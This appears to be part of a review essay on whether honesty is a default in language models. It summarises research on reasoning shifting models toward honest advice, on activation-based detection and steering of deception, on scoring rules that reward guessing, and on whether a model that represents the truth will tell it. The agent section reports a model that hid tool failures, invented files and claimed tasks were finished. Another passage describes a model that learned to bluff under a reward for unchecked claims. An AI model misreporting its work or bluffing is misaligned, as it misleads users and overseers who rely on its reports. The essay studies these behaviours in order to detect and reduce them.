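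Yuan and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation, in which honest answers occupy a large, connected region of activation space and deceptive ones occupy small, isolated regions. In their account, reasoning moves the model around this space, and because small regions are easier to leave, the model tends to end up in the large, honest one.

The researchers also tested this more directly by moving step by step between the activations of two responses that ended in the same recommendation. If the region between them is connected, the model should keep giving the same answer along the way. Gemma 3 12B did so on all 192 paths between honest responses and on 161 of the 192 between deceptive ones. Olmo 3 7B did so on every honest path but only half of the deceptive ones. But in Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, the answer stayed the same on every path of both kinds, and a difference between honest and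 deceptive responses appeared only when the researchers added noise. The islands therefore seem to exist only in some models.

They also made the models answer after each sentence of their reasoning. Runs of honest answers lasted longer than runs of deceptive ones, even in a sample with equal numbers of switches in each direction. This is better evidence than the flip rates, because it can't be explained as easily by the fact that most answers were honest.

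Another result fits the geometric account less well. Often the request to reason was enough to make a model switch to honesty before it had written a word. No reasoning had yet moved the model, so the request itself must have caused the switch. Perhaps a request to think carefully about a dilemma resembles the situations in which developers have trained models to give responsible advice. Noise also mostly had no effect when models answered at once. Yuan and colleagues suggest that noise has to build up over many steps to push a model off an island, but noise could equally work by changing the text of the reasoning, much as writing it again does.

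If honesty occupies a large region, training may be the reason. All of the models had been through the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and Yuan and colleagues ask whether this training makes deception fragile. Comparing the same models before and after it would help to answer that question. On average across pairs of models, only 17% of the dilemmas in which reasoning turned at least one model from deception to honesty did so for both. This low overlap suggests that something particular to each model also plays a part.

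The most basic limit is that the models only advised someone else to be honest and did not deceive anyone themselves. An adviser loses nothing by giving such advice, and the car seller would probably also tell a friend to admit to a bad gearbox. Yuan and colleagues contrast their models with people, who on Capraro's evidence become less honest when they have time to think. But Capraro's participants were deciding whether to lie for their own profit, and the human effect is in doubt.

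### Agents that hide a failure

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, studied a model that misreported its own work. They used Qwen 3 14B as an agent, meaning that it used software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Every task had an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file. The agent could report the problem, or it could guess, invent a file and present the task as finished. Nobody told it to deceive or offered it anything for doing so.

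The agent was sometimes deceptive anyway, which counts against the idea that models are honest whenever they have no incentive to lie. It is hard to say how often, because Li and colleagues selected equal numbers of honest and deceptive runs. It is also unclear what "no incentive" means for a model. If earlier training rewarded it for appearing to finish tasks, the habit could outlast the reward, just as a retired car seller might keep praising cars.

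Li and colleagues trained a detector on the agent's activations from the steps before the agent either admitted the problem or began to hide it. The detector separated future honest runs from deceptive ones with an AUROC of about 0.89, and did as well (0.90) without the last seven of those steps. With only the first step of a run, it did little better than chance (an average AUROC of 0.51), but the average rose to 0.80 after ten steps. So the agent does not seem to begin a task already intending to deceive the user.

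To change the outcome, they then averaged the difference between the activations of honest and deceptive runs and, whenever the detector flagged a run, added this difference to the agent's activations as it continued. The share of honest outcomes rose from 50.0% to 71.6%. It started at 50.0% because they had chosen 250 runs of each kind.

| What the flagged runs would have been | Number flagged | Honest after the change | Deceptive after the change | Unusable |
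|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 216 | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Honest | 48 | 35 | 13 | 0 |

The change gained 121 honest runs and lost 13, raising the total from 250 to 358 out of 500. This shows that the direction affects what the agent does, not only that a probe can read it. It is less clear that the direction represents honesty, because the honest response in every task was to report a problem. A direction that made the agent readier to give up would have produced the same improvement. Researchers could check this by making the same change on tasks that the agent can complete. A more honest agent would report success, while one readier to give up would start reporting failures that had not happened.

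Pushing the flagged runs towards "honesty" also made 13 of them deceptive, more than a quarter of those that would otherwise have been honest. Li and colleagues labelled runs by the agent's visible behaviour, so some of the deceptive ones may have been careless mistakes that the agent did not represent as false.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A model that lacks the answer to a question can still be honest by responding that it doesn't know. A guess is not necessarily a lie, since it may be the answer the model rates most likely. But a guess stated as fact misleads the user about how far to trust it.

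Simple arithmetic shows how training could encourage or discourage guessing. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model whose best guess has a chance q of being right gains on average by guessing when

q > c / (1 + c)

If there is no penalty for wrong answers, a model should guess whenever it has some chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, it should guess only when it is more likely right than wrong, and if a wrong answer loses 3, only when it is at least 75% sure. Too heavy a penalty can make a model say it doesn't know things it does know, as Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics model did with problems that it had reliably solved before. How often a model admits ignorance may therefore depend more on how its training scored guesses than on any natural tendency to be honest.

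### From knowing the truth to telling it

People who hope that honesty is the default often reason that a consistent liar has to keep track of the truth, so the truth is still present in the person or the model. Because telling it requires no invention, they expect it to come out once whatever is causing the lies is gone.

The first step is sound for lies that depend on the truth, such as always giving a rival the wrong bit. But for that very reason, finding the truth inside a model is poor evidence that the model will tell it. Bayes's rule shows why:

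odds of honesty after = odds before × (chance of finding the truth in an honest model / chance of finding it in a deceptive one)

If researchers would find the truth in 99% of honest models and 95% of deceptive ones, finding it in a model multiplies the odds that the model is honest by 1.04. Someone who thought honesty and deception equally likely would raise their estimate that the model is honest from 50% to 51%.

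The argument also assumes that the information in a model will influence what it says. Jayabahu shifted a reward-trained model's activations along a direction from which the truth could be read perfectly, but almost none of the model's lies were replaced by truthful answers.

The last step, that the truth will come out once the cause of the lies is gone, depends on the cause. When the cause was an instruction, switching off a few attention heads was enough to return Llama to its usual accuracy, because the model had been accurate before anyone told it to lie. In Bottman and Oblomkov's model, the cause was a reward for unchecked claims, and bluffing became the model's ordinary behaviour once the reward was high enough. Such a model has no honest default to return to without further training.

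Honesty can still be easier to restore in a model that represents the truth, because it does not have to relearn how to tell true from false. But the model can also use that knowledge to deceive. A seller who knows that a car's gearbox slips on hills can warn the buyer, or plan a test drive on flat roads.
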